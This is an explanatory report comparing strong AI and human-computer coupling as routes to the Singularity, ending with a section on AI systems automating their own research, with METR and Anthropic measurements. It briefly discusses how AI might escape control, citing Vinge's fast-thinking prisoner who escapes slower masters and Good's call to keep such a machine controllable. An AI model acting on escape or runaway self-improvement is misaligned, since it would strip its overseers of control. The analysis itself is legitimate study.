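# Two routes to the technological Singularity: strong AI and the joining of human minds to computers

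## What the Singularity is, and the two routes to it

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence. The literature describes two broad routes to it. Engineers might build machines that think better than people do, or people might join themselves to computers so closely that the person and the computer together count as superhuman.

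The present use of the word comes mainly from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *Technological Singularity*, an essay first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and that progress would become much faster once they were driving it. He saw no reason why that progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and Vinge (2010) kept to those dates.

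He expected a break with the past, based on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can imagine a situation and try out actions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a mind that could run such trials much faster still would be as different from present-day people as people are from other animals.

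Vinge (2005) explained the choice of word in a later talk. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regular property breaks down, though nothing has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s, in a conversation about ever-accelerating technical change. Vinge thought von Neumann was referring to ordinary progress, and insisted that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the Singularity. The word has since come to be used more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was already in the singularity, while also describing one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Under Vinge's definition, whether that claim is true depends on whether something more intelligent than people is now driving progress.

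Vinge also described what a world without a Singularity would look like. Hardware would become very powerful and then stop improving, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. In comments from 2003, he gave what he thought was a stronger reason to doubt that a Singularity would happen, which was that people might have the hardware and still fail to organise its parts into a superhuman whole. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware, so each doubling in hardware effectiveness would add the same fixed amount to software effectiveness.

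### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind the runaway in 1965, in a passage that Vinge quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

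Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. His prediction about its likely design was more accurate. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected it to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles later machines would devise for their own successors. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, he had already described the process of machines designing their successors in 1959.

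Good defines his machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but his argument for an intelligence explosion requires only that it surpass them at designing machines and at the research that design depends on. A person working with a computer could also take the first step, if together they could design a better machine than the best engineers can.

The two routes differ at the second step. When a machine designs a better machine, the product is the same kind of thing as its designer, so the process can repeat. A human-machine pair that designs a better computer improves only the machine half of the pair. The pair might also use its advantage to build a machine that needs no human partner, in which case the joining of humans and computers would lead to strong AI.

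The Singularity and the intelligence explosion are therefore related but distinct. The Singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over as the driver of progress, while an intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which each improved intelligence designs a better one. Its speed would depend on how much each round of improvement helps with the next. Vinge allowed for a "hard takeoff" of a few hundred hours and a "soft takeoff" of decades or even more than a century, and he would count either as a Singularity.

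### Faster thought and better thought

"Greater than human" can mean two things. One is what Vinge called "weak superhumanity", a mind that thinks as people do, only faster. He illustrated it with a prisoner locked in a house, with limited data access to the outside, whose masters think a million times more slowly than he does. A year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute on the masters' clock. Over some years of his own time, he would surely find a way to escape.

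"Strong superhumanity" means better thought, though Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what it would be like. He asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight if a dog's mind ran at very high speed. The original symposium text of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) adds that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it fast. *Can intelligence explode?* (Hutter, 2012) likewise separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence.

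Faster chips could make a human-level machine weakly superhuman without any new insight into intelligence. A computer does not speed up its user's neurons, however, so a person and computer working together can gain speed only in the computer's share of the work. Any improvement in the rest has to come from better thinking. Vinge expected strongly superhuman entities to communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than those of speech or writing, and the closest forms of human-machine coupling are meant to provide such links.

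### From four means to two routes

The 1993 essay lists four ways science might produce greater-than-human intelligence. They fall into two routes, depending on whether a human does part of the thinking.

| Vinge's means | Does a person do part of the thinking? | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent | No | Machine |
| Large networks that "wake up" together with their users | Yes, a great many people | Human-machine |
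| Interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent | Yes | Human-machine |
| Biological improvement of the human intellect | Yes, but no computer need take part | Neither, strictly |

Vinge himself grouped networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification (IA), in contrast to AI, and later added bioscience to the group. He thought IA was very likely the easier route. He also expanded his list of scenarios, and Gizmodo reported a version with five, including one he called Digital Gaia, in which a network of embedded microprocessors becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. If such a network thinks without people, it belongs to the machine route.

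The machine route to the Singularity is to build strong AI that works without a human as part of its thinking. People may still design the machine, pay for it and tell it what to do. The human-machine route is to couple people with computers so closely that the combination is superhuman. Both routes use much of the same technology, and Vinge expected advances in either to be useful in the other.

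The phrase "strong AI" has two senses. Engineers and forecasters use it for a machine that can do the whole range of human intellectual work, and Vinge used it in roughly this sense when he weighed the case for strong AI by the growth of computing power. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used it for the claim, which he rejected, that running the right program is enough to give a computer a mind. In his best-known example, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the questions or the answers.

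From here on, this report uses "strong AI" only in the engineering sense. Good's definition concerns what a machine can do, and a machine that did research better than any scientist would speed up progress whether or not it understood or felt anything. Vinge's word "awake" hints at consciousness, though he put it in quotation marks.

### How close the coupling can be

The loosest form of the human-machine route is a person using a screen and keyboard. In 1993 Vinge thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation, even one without a network connection, could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. The next step is interfaces that free the user from the desk. Vinge noted that people were already putting plenty of effort into these for commercial reasons, and today they include phones, watches and smart glasses. Information still passes through the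 eyes, ears, voice and fingers.

Implants can bypass those channels. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, or writes signals into it, without using muscles or senses. The idea is about as old as Good's machine. The earliest story Vinge knew of about amplifying intelligence by linking a brain to a computer was Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die", published in 1962.

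Vinge's 1993 essay ordered the possibilities by difficulty. Artificial limbs were the near-term step, since engineers could already make transducers between nerve and silicon. He thought direct links into the brain were feasible at low bit rates, and that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to work through menus.

A connection into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require detailed knowledge of how vision is wired and an enormous network of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a new high-bandwidth path to those the brain already has would be far harder. He wrote that simply inserting a grid of receivers into a brain would certainly fail, and he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might develop with the grid already in place.

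In the most advanced form of joining human minds to computers, the computer becomes something like another layer of the brain. Vinge credits this picture to the writer David Brin, in which the computer supplies processing power that can grow as needed and the organic part supplies desires and goals.

Coupling can also include more people. Vinge wanted researchers to regard a team on a local network as a combined organism, and he called the Internet a combined human and machine tool. A closer link between a person and a computer does not necessarily make the pair more intelligent, and a well-organised team using ordinary screens could in principle outperform one person with an implant.

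### Amplified humans, copied brains and edited genes

In the overview chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays for and against the idea, Eden, Moor and colleagues divide the routes differently. They describe two "distinct and very different scenarios". In one, software-based minds repeatedly improve themselves, leading to an intelligence explosion. In the other, technologies that enhance people, above all their cognitive abilities, lead to a posthuman race that overcomes human limits and conquers ageing, disease and death. They cite Vinge's 1993 essay for the machine scenario, although three of his four means keep a role for people.

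On their account, the two scenarios share acceleration and discontinuity. Some quantity grows at an increasing rate, and the growth leads to a turning point in human history. They count a text as being about a Singularity if and only if it has both features. This test is looser than Vinge's, since an economic upheaval could pass it without any superhuman intelligence. Miłkowski (2013), in *Review by Marcin Miłkowski*, concluded from the volume that the concept is ambiguous, with some contributors expecting superhuman AI and others posthuman cyborgs.

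The second scenario is also much wider than the human-machine route and includes genetic enhancement. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) describes human beings as "recursively self-improving organic robots" able to rewrite their own genetic code. The result would be a Singularity of human intelligence, but it falls outside both routes because the enhanced thinker need not contain a computer.

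Copying a brain into software, or "uploading", is hard to classify for the opposite reason. The copy would run on a computer with no living person attached, as strong AI would, but its design would come from a particular human brain. Eden and colleagues place uploads with the posthumans, and Vinge lists them among the "human-centered possibilities". Whether an upload belongs to the machine route depends on whether the copy counts as a human being, which is not an engineering question.

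### What counts as arriving first

Asking which route comes first requires an endpoint that either could reach. That endpoint is the first system, either a machine alone or a person joined to a computer, that does research better than the best unaided people and so speeds up the development of its successor.

Both halves of the test are necessary. Vinge's graduate with a workstation could already beat unaided people on written tests in 1993, and no runaway followed. The second half must also be read strictly, because computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, and on a lenient reading any engineer with a laptop already meets it. Vinge himself allowed that every improvement in people's access to information is "in some sense" a gain over natural intelligence. But under his definition of the Singularity, the greater intelligence has to be what drives progress, and its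 successors have to arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. Nobody has fixed how large the speed-up must be, so people could dispute the date even after the event.

Mixed cases will also be hard to classify, because a researcher may direct a machine that does nearly all of the work. The test is whether the machine would still outdo the best people at research if the researcher left. If it would, the machine route has reached the threshold. If the results would fall back to what people or machines can manage separately, the researcher was part of the thinking, and the pair has reached the threshold together.

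## Vinge's case that joining people to computers is the easier route

The idea behind Vinge's case for IA is about thirty years older than his 1993 essay. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would soon work together as closely as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, whose larva feeds inside the tree. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work.

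Licklider's evidence came from trying to keep track of what he did in his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours putting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He was also embarrassed to notice that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

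He admitted that one subject was an inadequate sample. Even if a computer did all the preparation instantly, the tasks that took the other 15 per cent of his time would take as long as before, so he could work at most about 6.7 times faster. Any larger gain would have to come from speeding up the thinking or from attempting problems he had previously avoided.

Licklider was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he first expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own until 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

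He also described systems whose human operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. He called these "semi-automatic" and did not count them as symbiosis, because the people were there more to help the machines than to be helped by them.

### Engelbart's tools for making tools

Two years later Douglas Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, worked out how such a partnership might improve itself. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he treated a trained person, together with tools, language and working methods, as a single system to be improved. He doubted that intelligence was the limiting factor in a person's effectiveness. Dozens of disciplines could contribute improvements to the system, and he expected each improvement to lead to others. He saw no particular reason why the gains should not be comparable to those in personal travel since the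 days of horseback and sailing boats.

Engelbart planned to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to achieve later ones. He recommended starting with groups of four to six programmers, who would build tools for their own programming. Programs are easy to test, since they either work or they don't, and better programming would speed up the research on augmentation. He called this the "regenerative feature" of his plan, because the researchers would be making better tools for a class of people that included themselves.

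This is much like Good's loop, except that people remain part of it. Engelbart described it three years before Good published his paper. It also partly answers the objection that a human-machine pair can improve only its machine half, because better language, methods and training change how the human half works, although the brain stays the same.

Nobody knew how large the gains might be. In a fictional passage by Engelbart, an imaginary user of the system says that three people working together on it are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it. Nobody had built the system when Engelbart wrote this, so the figure is only an illustration.

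### The argument of 1993

Vinge made his own case for IA in a few sentences. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

1. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems of producing an intelligent being, and human beings are the solution.
2. Building up from what people already are should be easier than working out what they are and then building a machine that is all of that.
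3. Every improvement in people's ability to get information and pass it on is already, in some sense, a gain over natural intelligence.
4. Therefore IA is very likely a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI alone.

Vinge offered two precedents from biology and called them conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on the growth of crystals. The biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism, in which different organisms live together and benefit each other, is a great driving force in evolution.

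The two precedents suggest different outcomes. Present-day life does not depend on crystals, so if Cairns-Smith was right, the adjunct eventually stopped needing its host. In Vinge's comparison, the computer is the adjunct and people are the host, which would give the same order of events as Licklider's, with partnership first and machines alone later. Margulis's mutualism is a better model for a lasting partnership. But neither precedent is a reason to expect a partnership to develop faster than a machine built from scratch.

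Vinge also listed projects that would take on special significance if he was right. Most of them needed no contact with the brain, and he thought that ordinary computer science departments could do them:

- Researchers could take problems usually left to machines and give people displays and controls for working on them. His example was hill-climbing, in which a program looks for the best solution by making one small improvement after another. A person's intuition might help when the problem has too many dimensions to picture easily.
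- Artists and graphics programs could work as partners, with the machine generating images and the person supplying the taste.
- Decision support systems, which he thought behaved too much like oracles, could take guidance from their users as well as give them information.
- Teams could have a new "Rules of Order" for meetings over a network, which would keep the group's attention on the task and separate each member's expertise from their ego.

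He also proposed letting teams of people and computers compete in chess tournaments. For the longer term, he suggested composite systems in which living tissue would supply whatever features engineers did not yet understand well enough to build.

### A head start is not speed

The weak point in the argument is the step from the premises to the conclusion. The premise about evolution concerns only how far each route has left to go, but the time a route takes also depends on the speed of progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human-machine route has one unit left and covers a twentieth of a unit each year, while the machine route has ten units left and covers one each year. Despite its head start, the human-machine route would take twenty years and the machine route ten.

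So it matters how easily people can be improved, and evolution having produced a working brain does not make that brain easy to modify. The premise about understanding has also become less plausible. Vinge assumed that the builders of AI would first have to work out what people are, but engineers train today's large neural networks on data and did not need a theory of the human mind to start. A close connection to the brain, however, does require detailed knowledge of how the brain works. The premise still holds for looser forms of coupling, since people can use a screen without anyone knowing how they think.

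Vinge's premise about access to information rests on real gains, but they may be far too small to meet his own definition of the Singularity.

### The cyborg horse

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want AI research halted because they think superhuman AI would be fatal to humanity, use an analogy to make the point about speed. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website for their 2025 book, compares augmented people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year of the Model T Ford. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a cyborg horse could in principle match the fastest racing car. But they argue that nobody would build one before racing cars, or at around the same time, even if work had started up to twenty years before the first mass-market car.

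Horses are a good test of Vinge's reasoning that it is easier to build on what evolution has already produced than to start from scratch. Horses already had legs, lungs, balance and the ability to find their own food, while the makers of cars had to start with an engine and wheels. The horse's head start did not help, because engines were easier to improve than horses.

For people, the hard part is connecting the brain to the computer. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that screens already carry information from the internet into the brain, and that the visual system is good at absorbing it. To do better than a screen, an implant would have to connect in the right way with a person's thoughts, unspoken beliefs and existing skills, and they think scientists are far from knowing the "data format" the brain uses for these. They add that partial discoveries about that format might help AI researchers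 before biologists could finish the work. Vinge also said advances on one route would often help the other, but he did not consider which would benefit sooner.

The analogy is weak evidence because everyone already knows its outcome, and somebody could choose another in which the improved original won. But it exposes an ambiguity in Engelbart's comparison with travel. People travel faster than they did on horseback because they changed vehicles, without having to improve the horse. If the person in a human-machine pair is like the rider, any better machine will carry them further. But the person also has to do part of the thinking, so they are at least partly like the horse.

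Yudkowsky and Soares also address a harder question than Vinge did. They ask whether augmented people could compete with a superintelligence, and say no. Vinge's claim was about the easiest way to get past the human level. Augmented people might outperform ordinary people while AI was still weak, and fall behind AI later. Yudkowsky and Soares still favour augmenting people, because smarter people might help humanity find a way out of the danger, but they do not think it can replace halting AI research.

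### When the easy gains run out

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in a 1998 debate on Vinge's essay. He described a common picture of the runaway, in which an engineer works on becoming 1 per cent smarter, then uses the extra intelligence to do it again. This assumes that each improvement is as hard as the last, but Hanson thought they would get harder because people tend to make the easiest ones first.

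The outcome depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the first improvement of 1 per cent takes a year, and each later one takes less time in proportion to the engineer's greater intelligence. The second then takes 1/1.01 of a year, the third 1/1.01² of a year, and so on. An unlimited number of improvements would take 101 years in total, so intelligence would become infinite by then. If each improvement is also 1 per cent harder than the one before, the two effects cancel, every improvement takes a year, and intelligence grows at a steady 1 per cent a year with no explosion. If each is 2 per cent harder, growth slows.

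Hanson's examples were mostly about people. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve with practice, but by less and less. Average scores on intelligence tests rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate.

His example of engineers is the most directly relevant to IA. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, yet Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had not sped up. The engineers got smarter, but their design problems also got harder. This is a fair test of Engelbart's loop, since these engineers were using computers to design better computers. The tools may still have been useful, because progress might have slowed without them.

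Engelbart's advice to take the quickest gains first also makes Hanson's problem more likely, since it leaves the harder gains for later. Engelbart expected plenty of gains to remain because he thought improvements would continue until every contributing discipline stopped advancing. He may have been right about how many gains there were, but he had no measurements to support it.

Diminishing returns could slow machines as well, so Hanson's objection does not by itself favour the machine route. They are a bigger problem for a human-machine pair if part of the pair cannot be improved at all, whereas designers can in principle replace any part of a machine. However good Licklider's computer became, for example, the 15 per cent of his time that he spent on his own thinking would still limit how fast he could work.

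### A reply on Vinge's behalf

The best defence of Vinge starts from his remark that advances in AI will often be useful for intelligence amplification (IA). A person can work with whatever machine exists at the time. If an expert can correct the best machine and knows when to leave it alone, the pair should do at least as well as the machine alone, and better for as long as the expert has something to add. The pair would then surpass the best unaided people no later than the machine alone would.

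Pairing a person with a computer avoids much of the trouble with the cyborg horse. The person doesn't have to be as improvable as the machine, because most of the pair's improvement comes from the machine. The pairing also needs no implant. The threshold is low in one respect too, since the human half starts at the level of the best people, while a machine alone has to reach that level.

However, the defence holds only under certain conditions. An expert who overrules the machine when it is right will make the results worse, and one who takes a day to check an hour's work may lose more time than the corrections are worth. The pair's lead is also temporary, because the person has less to add as the machine improves, and eventually nothing. If the machine quickly went from well below the best researchers to well above them, the lead might be too brief to matter.

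So the case for IA is stronger on which route is easier to start than on which goes further. Licklider drew the same distinction in 1960.

### What Vinge had changed by 2010

Vinge himself became less confident in IA. Replying to his critics in *Singularity* in September 1998, Vinge (1998) agreed that IA might develop slowly, though he thought it might be explosive once it happened. He also ranked the possibilities by likelihood, while calling the exercise foolish. He ranked first a very fast takeoff through large numbers of small networked devices, the scenario he later called Digital Gaia. He ranked second no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software. IA tied for third with "Metaman", a gentler scenario in which humanity and its technology grow into one larger organism.

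By 2007 Vinge expected AIs to drive the Singularity, according to *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Stewart Brand's summary of a talk Vinge gave that year. Brand reports that Vinge also expected AIs to pass human ability with shocking suddenness once they could educate themselves.

In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a 2010 talk, Vinge (2010) listed four paths: AI, IA, computer networks together with humanity, and Digital Gaia. He described them as concurrent and interacting, and did not rank them by difficulty. He now thought the breadth of the work was one of the strongest reasons to expect a Singularity. Biological improvement, which Gizmodo had reported as a separate scenario in 2008, was no longer on the list.

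Under the heading of IA, Vinge wrote that biological life has its virtues, but that in this context it "doesn't have legs". He made a similar point about networks, where the human side could never have more than a few billion people, however good the connections became, while the machine side had far more room to grow. Although Vinge had made the case for the head start himself, his argument here comes very close to the objection that a head start does not make up for slow improvement.

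Vinge still saw a role for humans, arguing that people and their near-term enhancements were a kind of "first-mover", able to keep up with early events and perhaps influence them. This is a more modest claim than the one he made in 1993. He also suggested that machines might never overcome some of their deficiencies compared with biological life, and that even very capable machines might want to keep ordinary humans as a backup in case of disaster.

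### Whether this route would be safer

Vinge also wanted IA to work for the sake of safety. In 1993 he hoped that studying it would reveal clearly safer ways to reach the Singularity, because it would let people take part in what came next. In his most hopeful version of the future, human beings became their own successors, and their knowledge of where they came from tempered any injustice.

Vinge was unsure whether IA would be safer than AI, but he was sure that it deserved consideration and might give people more options. He thought that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution had left people inclined to treat competition as deadly, even though losers in the modern world can often copy the winners or join them, and an amplified person would keep those instincts. A mind built from scratch might be more benign than one descended from animals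 with claws and teeth. He gave no evidence that it would be, and in the same essay he named human extinction as one possible result of the Singularity.

Vinge was also unsure how much of the original person would survive. He argued that a mind would have to keep growing to live indefinitely, and asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have with the person it used to be. If it would have very little, starting from a human being offers less protection than it seems to.

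In 2010 Vinge said that many enthusiasts found IA comforting because people who were getting smarter all the time might find the Singularity as easy to follow as earlier technological revolutions. He did not think extreme IA would be especially safe if it came abruptly, because people are "naturally bloody-minded". But he thought it could also come gradually, and that IA and networks together offered some hope that something like humanity could guide what followed. A gradual approach, however, gives machines more time to reach superhuman intelligence first.

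## How machine intelligence could improve itself

Machines could begin to drive their own progress once AI systems do a large part of AI research. An AI system helps build a better model, which can then do more of the work on the next one. I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, but it can start long before a machine surpasses people at everything, with a system that helps only a little.

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how its staff came to use AI in their own work. Until 2023 they wrote code by hand. For the next two years they copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used coding agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps and can edit whole files. Agents now run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. Anthropic divides the work of building a model into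 engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. An AI system would have to do both to build its successor alone.

Anthropic calls that last stage "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted that some people use the term for any feedback from AI into better AI, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Automation does not guarantee acceleration, because a laboratory with no human staff might still improve its models more and more slowly if each improvement was harder to find than the last.

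### Why software suits the loop

A person takes more than twenty years to become a researcher, but a trained model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy quickly, running as many copies as the available computers can hold. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Better chips also make each copy run faster.

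Engineers can examine a model in ways that are impossible with a living brain. They can stop it in the middle of a task, change one thing and run it again from the same point, or compare two versions on thousands of identical problems. They can read every number in the model, although they still understand little of what the numbers mean. When they find a better training method, they can train a new model with it and replace every copy of the old one at once.

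Much of the engineering work in building AI can also be checked quickly, for example by measuring whether a program runs faster. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. So AI has improved fastest at easily checked work, which makes up much of the engineering side of building AI.

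### A simple equation for the loop

A one-line model shows what would decide whether the loop runs away:

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here A is research capability, dA/dt is how fast it improves, k sets the initial speed, and r is the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of k·A^(r−1), and there are three cases:

- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. Capability keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.
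- If r equals 1, the growth rate stays at k and capability grows exponentially.
- If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and capability heads for infinity at a definite date.

Suppose A starts at 1, k is 0.5 a year and r is 1.5. Rearranging the equation gives A^(−1.5) dA = 0.5 dt. Integrating from t = 0 gives 2 − 2/√A = 0.5t, so A = 1/(1 − t/4)². The denominator reaches zero at year 4. The table compares this case with two others that have the same starting value and k.

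| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | no finite value |

After one year the three are hard to tell apart. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true by the runaway date, because chips, electricity or ideas run short. The date is also very sensitive to r. Changing r to 1.1 and keeping everything else the same moves it from year 4 to year 20.

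The same equation describes Hanson's engineer. The value of r is 2 if every 1 per cent improvement is equally hard, 1 if each is 1 per cent harder than the last, and 0 if each is 2 per cent harder than the last.

Fast progress alone does not show that r is above 1, because a large k can also produce it for a while. With k at 2 and r at only 0.5, capability would stay ahead of the runaway case until year 3, when both would reach 16. By year 4 it would reach 25, while the runaway case would have grown without limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this distinction with a similar model, in which higher baseline productivity speeds up research without changing whether the process amplifies itself. In that model, self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration, and several laboratories that share their improvements can reach it together even if none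 of them would alone.

### What r stands for, and what holds it down

The quantity r is the percentage by which yearly improvement rises when research capability rises by 1 per cent. A more capable system gets more research done, which raises r, but the remaining ideas may be harder to find, which would lower it.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate two effects of past progress in algorithmic efficiency on further progress. Efficiency is higher when a developer needs less computing power to train a model to a given level. Past progress affects further progress directly, usually by using up the easy ideas. It also acts through AI, since better algorithms make better models, which help to find more algorithms. When the two effects add up to more than 1, they call the result a self-sustaining acceleration. The test assumes a fixed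 supply of human researchers and computing power, so any acceleration must come from AI.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1, and steady progress has required more and more researchers. Studies of software have the same result when they leave out help from AI. Good was therefore too quick to treat an intelligence explosion as certain.

Computing power, or "compute", is the most obvious limit. An idea for improving AI is usually a guess until somebody trains a model with it, which takes chips and time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used only about 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If AI systems produced ten times as many ideas but had no more chips to test them, most of the ideas would have to wait. In the extreme case, where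 experiments alone set the pace, a cleverer system would add nothing to yearly improvement and r would fall to zero. But a cleverer system might choose better experiments and need fewer of them. Attempts to measure how far thinking can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

Other limits could also slow self-improvement. Some algorithms may help only in very large models, in which case better algorithms would stop helping unless training compute kept growing. Good data may run short. A program that already uses 50 per cent of its chips' capacity can at most double in speed. If training depends on two processes and AI can improve only one of them, the other eventually limits progress, and Cunningham and colleagues expect a "growth spurt" that stalls.

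Better models could relieve some of this pressure by earning revenue that pays for more chips. But this second loop depends on factories, power stations and planning approval. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of progress towards automated research is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives an AI model the same tasks and estimates the task length, measured in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of 12 hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours, though the model may take much less time.

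*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. To place a model accurately, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the collection. The next record, for Claude Mythos Preview, was "at least" 16 hours.

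METR raised this ceiling on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that they added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and that the exponential trend held. Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for this task length, which is a tenfold rise each year. METR had earlier estimated a doubling every seven months, or about a 3.3-fold rise each year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January 2026 revision.

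This trend cannot be used directly in the equation, which assumes that only AI is improving. Training compute has also grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the leading laboratories doubled or tripled their staff each year between 2023 and 2025. In addition, a tenfold longer horizon does not mean ten times the research capability.

AI may also perform much worse on real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google and concludes that AI begins to fail at far shorter task lengths when the work is messy. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than people had predicted by extending METR's trend. Staff may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, his comparison is a good reason to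 treat time horizons as a measure of performance on tidy, checkable tasks and to apply them cautiously to research as a whole.

### What Anthropic has measured

By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That share is measured in lines that reached production. Company leaders have cited 90 per cent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code.

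The share of code lines written by AI does not measure its share of the effort. The typical engineer now merges about eight times as much code each day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It has also found that human review is now the bottleneck, with code piling up to be checked.

In 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90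 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. The index measures who does the work and does not directly measure speed. If the tasks Claude leads had taken up 26 per cent of everyone's time and now took none, the remaining 74 per cent would take as long as before, so the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with other tasks would increase that speedup, and time spent on supervision would reduce it.

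In a controlled test, Anthropic also asks each new model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. The gain depends heavily on how much the original code can be improved, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training.

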